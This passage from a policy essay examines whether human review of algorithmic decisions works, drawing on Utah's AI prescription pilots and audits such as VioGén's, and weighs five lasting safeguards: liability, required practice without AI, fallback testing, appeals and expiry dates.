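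Green finds that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, as many of the experiments on reviewers suggest. Working conditions add to the problem. Green remarks in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

The other flaw follows from this. If everybody believes a person will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing even though the developer kept its method secret. One of the court's reasons was that judges could disregard the score. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official who signed.

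Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain why using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This might have stopped Robodebt, since the department would have had to defend income averaging in public. But an agency willing to leave averaging out of its Cabinet proposal could mislead a public review too. Justifications can also become routine paperwork. De Troya and colleagues note that a fundamental rights assessment used by Dutch agencies, which the AI Act is set to make mandatory, mainly helps an organisation reflect on its own plans and gives outside auditors little to enforce. But they cite research in which having to publish a register of algorithms made organisations take stock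 of their systems and the risks.

### Can better review work?

Other researchers, such as Gaube and colleagues, treat weak oversight as a design problem. The child welfare staff and lung pathologists described earlier often resisted the machine's mistakes, which gives this view some support. Reviewers may do even better if they record their own answer before seeing the machine's and if managers regularly test them with planted errors.

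Green also accepts that some designs might help, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do until somebody has tested them in the office that would use them. Green would keep the algorithm out until then. That seems right for a system that can take away a family's rent money, but the decision should also take into account how well the current process works. If caseworkers wrongly refuse a large share of claimants, waiting for perfect evidence about the software also does harm.

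Audits rarely measure whether reviewers catch errors. One came close when it examined VioGén, a system Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers can change the system's score, but in 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept it about 95% of the time. This is worrying but doesn't prove that they reviewed the scores badly, because most of the scores may have been right. To test the officers' review, an auditor would have to find a set of wrong scores and count how many the officers changed.

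### Utah's plan to reduce review in stages

Most of the policies Green reviewed require some human role but don't plan for it to shrink. Utah has planned for that in a pilot described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). An AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

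The pilot is one of three that Utah added in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Acne is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes with skin creams do little damage.

These stages depend on the number of patients, and a small number can't rule out rare errors. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. If one prescription in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, and a 61% chance that the first 500 include none.

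The physician may also miss errors. If she notices only half of them, 100 approvals without a correction are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Before the state first reduces review, it should therefore require evidence of how well the physician catches errors, as well as evidence about the AI. She could choose a treatment for each patient before seeing the AI's choice, and a second physician could settle any disagreements. Including a few invented patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions would show how often she notices a mistake.

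Before review is limited to a sample, the evidence should include patient outcomes. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so if Nolla signed up 100 patients a week, it would reach the 500th before anyone knew whether the first prescriptions had helped. A minimum follow-up period would prevent this. Somebody should also contact patients who don't come back, since a patient whose rash wasn't acne may have gone to another doctor.

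In the last stage, the size of the sample matters most. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20 at random. If one prescription in 1,000 has a serious error, about 52 patients a year would receive a harmful prescription, and there is a 35% chance that the year's checks would include none of them. Physicians would do better to check a smaller random sample and more of the unusual cases. The state should also decide in advance how many errors would bring back full review, and restart the count whenever the company changes the model.

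Utah has some other protections. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It can share de-identified patient data with auditors the state has vetted. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) also reports a role for outside evaluators, who have less reason than the company to overlook bad results.

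The stages themselves can be contentious, as in an earlier Utah pilot. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes checks on the first 250 patients in real time and on the next 1,000 afterwards. The difference matters because 250 patients spread across 190 drugs would average little more than one check per drug.

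In April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Hooper Lundy says the incidents reported by then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the board could only recommend, and that the pilot was still running after seven months. Utah planned to judge the pilot on prompt refills, access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. The pilot could do well on all of these measures while physicians slowly got out of practice at checking renewals.

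### Five safeguards that could last

Rules about who signs a decision are easy to satisfy on paper. Five other safeguards could support these rules during a plateau in AI progress, though the evidence for each is limited. Some would work better than others after an institution had lost its experts.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | If the experts have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for errors | Economic models and studies of medical lawsuits | Victims struggle to prove a mistake |
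| Required practice without AI | Airline rules and pilot tests | Too late for those who have left, but can train new staff |
| Tested fallback capacity | Continuity tests in finance | The test reveals the loss |
| Rights of appeal | Court and tribunal records | Nobody can judge the appeal independently |
| Expiry dates | Mostly examples | The institution has to renew |

Liability, like the fine in the two-firm game, makes it expensive to drop review. But the threat of lawsuits can make people do more without clearly improving the results. For many years, active-duty members of the US armed forces couldn't sue over treatment in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that this immunity reduced the intensity of their hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. A company facing liability for AI errors might similarly add signatures and paperwork instead of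 careful checks. Liability is also weak where each error does little harm, because hardly anybody would sue over, for example, an acne cream that didn't work.

Required practice addresses skill loss directly. US aviation rules show that a regulator can require it across a whole industry, but they don't show how much skill it preserves. Pilots' thinking skills held up less well than their hand-flying, so a benefits office should have staff practise whole claims, including the phone calls, not just the forms. It would also have to protect practice time from budget cuts, which the hospital staff who planned radiation treatment couldn't do.

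Tests can reveal a loss of fallback capacity before an emergency does. Since January 2025, EU law has required most financial firms to test their continuity plans every year. These tests mainly cover computer systems, but an office could test its staff in a similar way by turning off its AI for a week. The example office receives about 960 claims a week. If its staff could decide only 300 without AI, a month's outage would leave about 2,600 people waiting. A colleague should also check the decisions, because staff could get through the queue by deciding claims badly.

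The most direct evidence is on appeals, and it is mixed. In both Michigan and Australia, appeals corrected individual decisions but did not promptly correct the system behind them. Green also considers the appeal rights in many oversight policies weak. Appeals would protect more people if agencies had to publish how often they succeed and suspend automated refusals when the success rate passed a set limit. Agencies should also send some refusals to an independent reviewer even if the claimant has not appealed.

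An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to continue only if the arrangement ends by default, as Utah's contract does. The AI Act has a weaker version, under which the European Commission's powers to adjust parts of the law last five years and then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Even a strict expiry date does little if an office has dismissed its caseworkers, because letting the system lapse would stop the payments. The office should have to pass a fallback test before each renewal.

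If AI stops improving and a government can afford only one of these safeguards, tested fallback capacity looks like the best choice. It would keep some people able to recognise wrongful refusals, though it wouldn't find those refusals on its own. Appeals and expiry dates both depend on such people. I am less confident in this ranking than in the case for combining the safeguards, because no study has compared them.

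### Writing rules for AI that has stopped improving

Some rules would be much easier to write if AI stopped improving. The standards that delayed Article 14 would no longer have to cover future kinds of system, and regulators could use years of evidence about the same model. They could replace a vague duty of "meaningful" review with a specific one. For example, if a system often got self-employed people's claims wrong, they could require a phone call before it refused one. Utah could also give more weight to the results from its first 500 patients, because the same system would treat the 5,000th.

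Enforcement would improve less, because an inspector can check a model's version in minutes but still has to find out whether a caseworker read the file. The institution can also change how it uses a fixed system, as the benefits office did, and a rule that applied only to new designs would not cover such changes. Regulators would need to require a new justification whenever an institution reduces the time for review, gives the system more authority or cuts the staff who could replace it.
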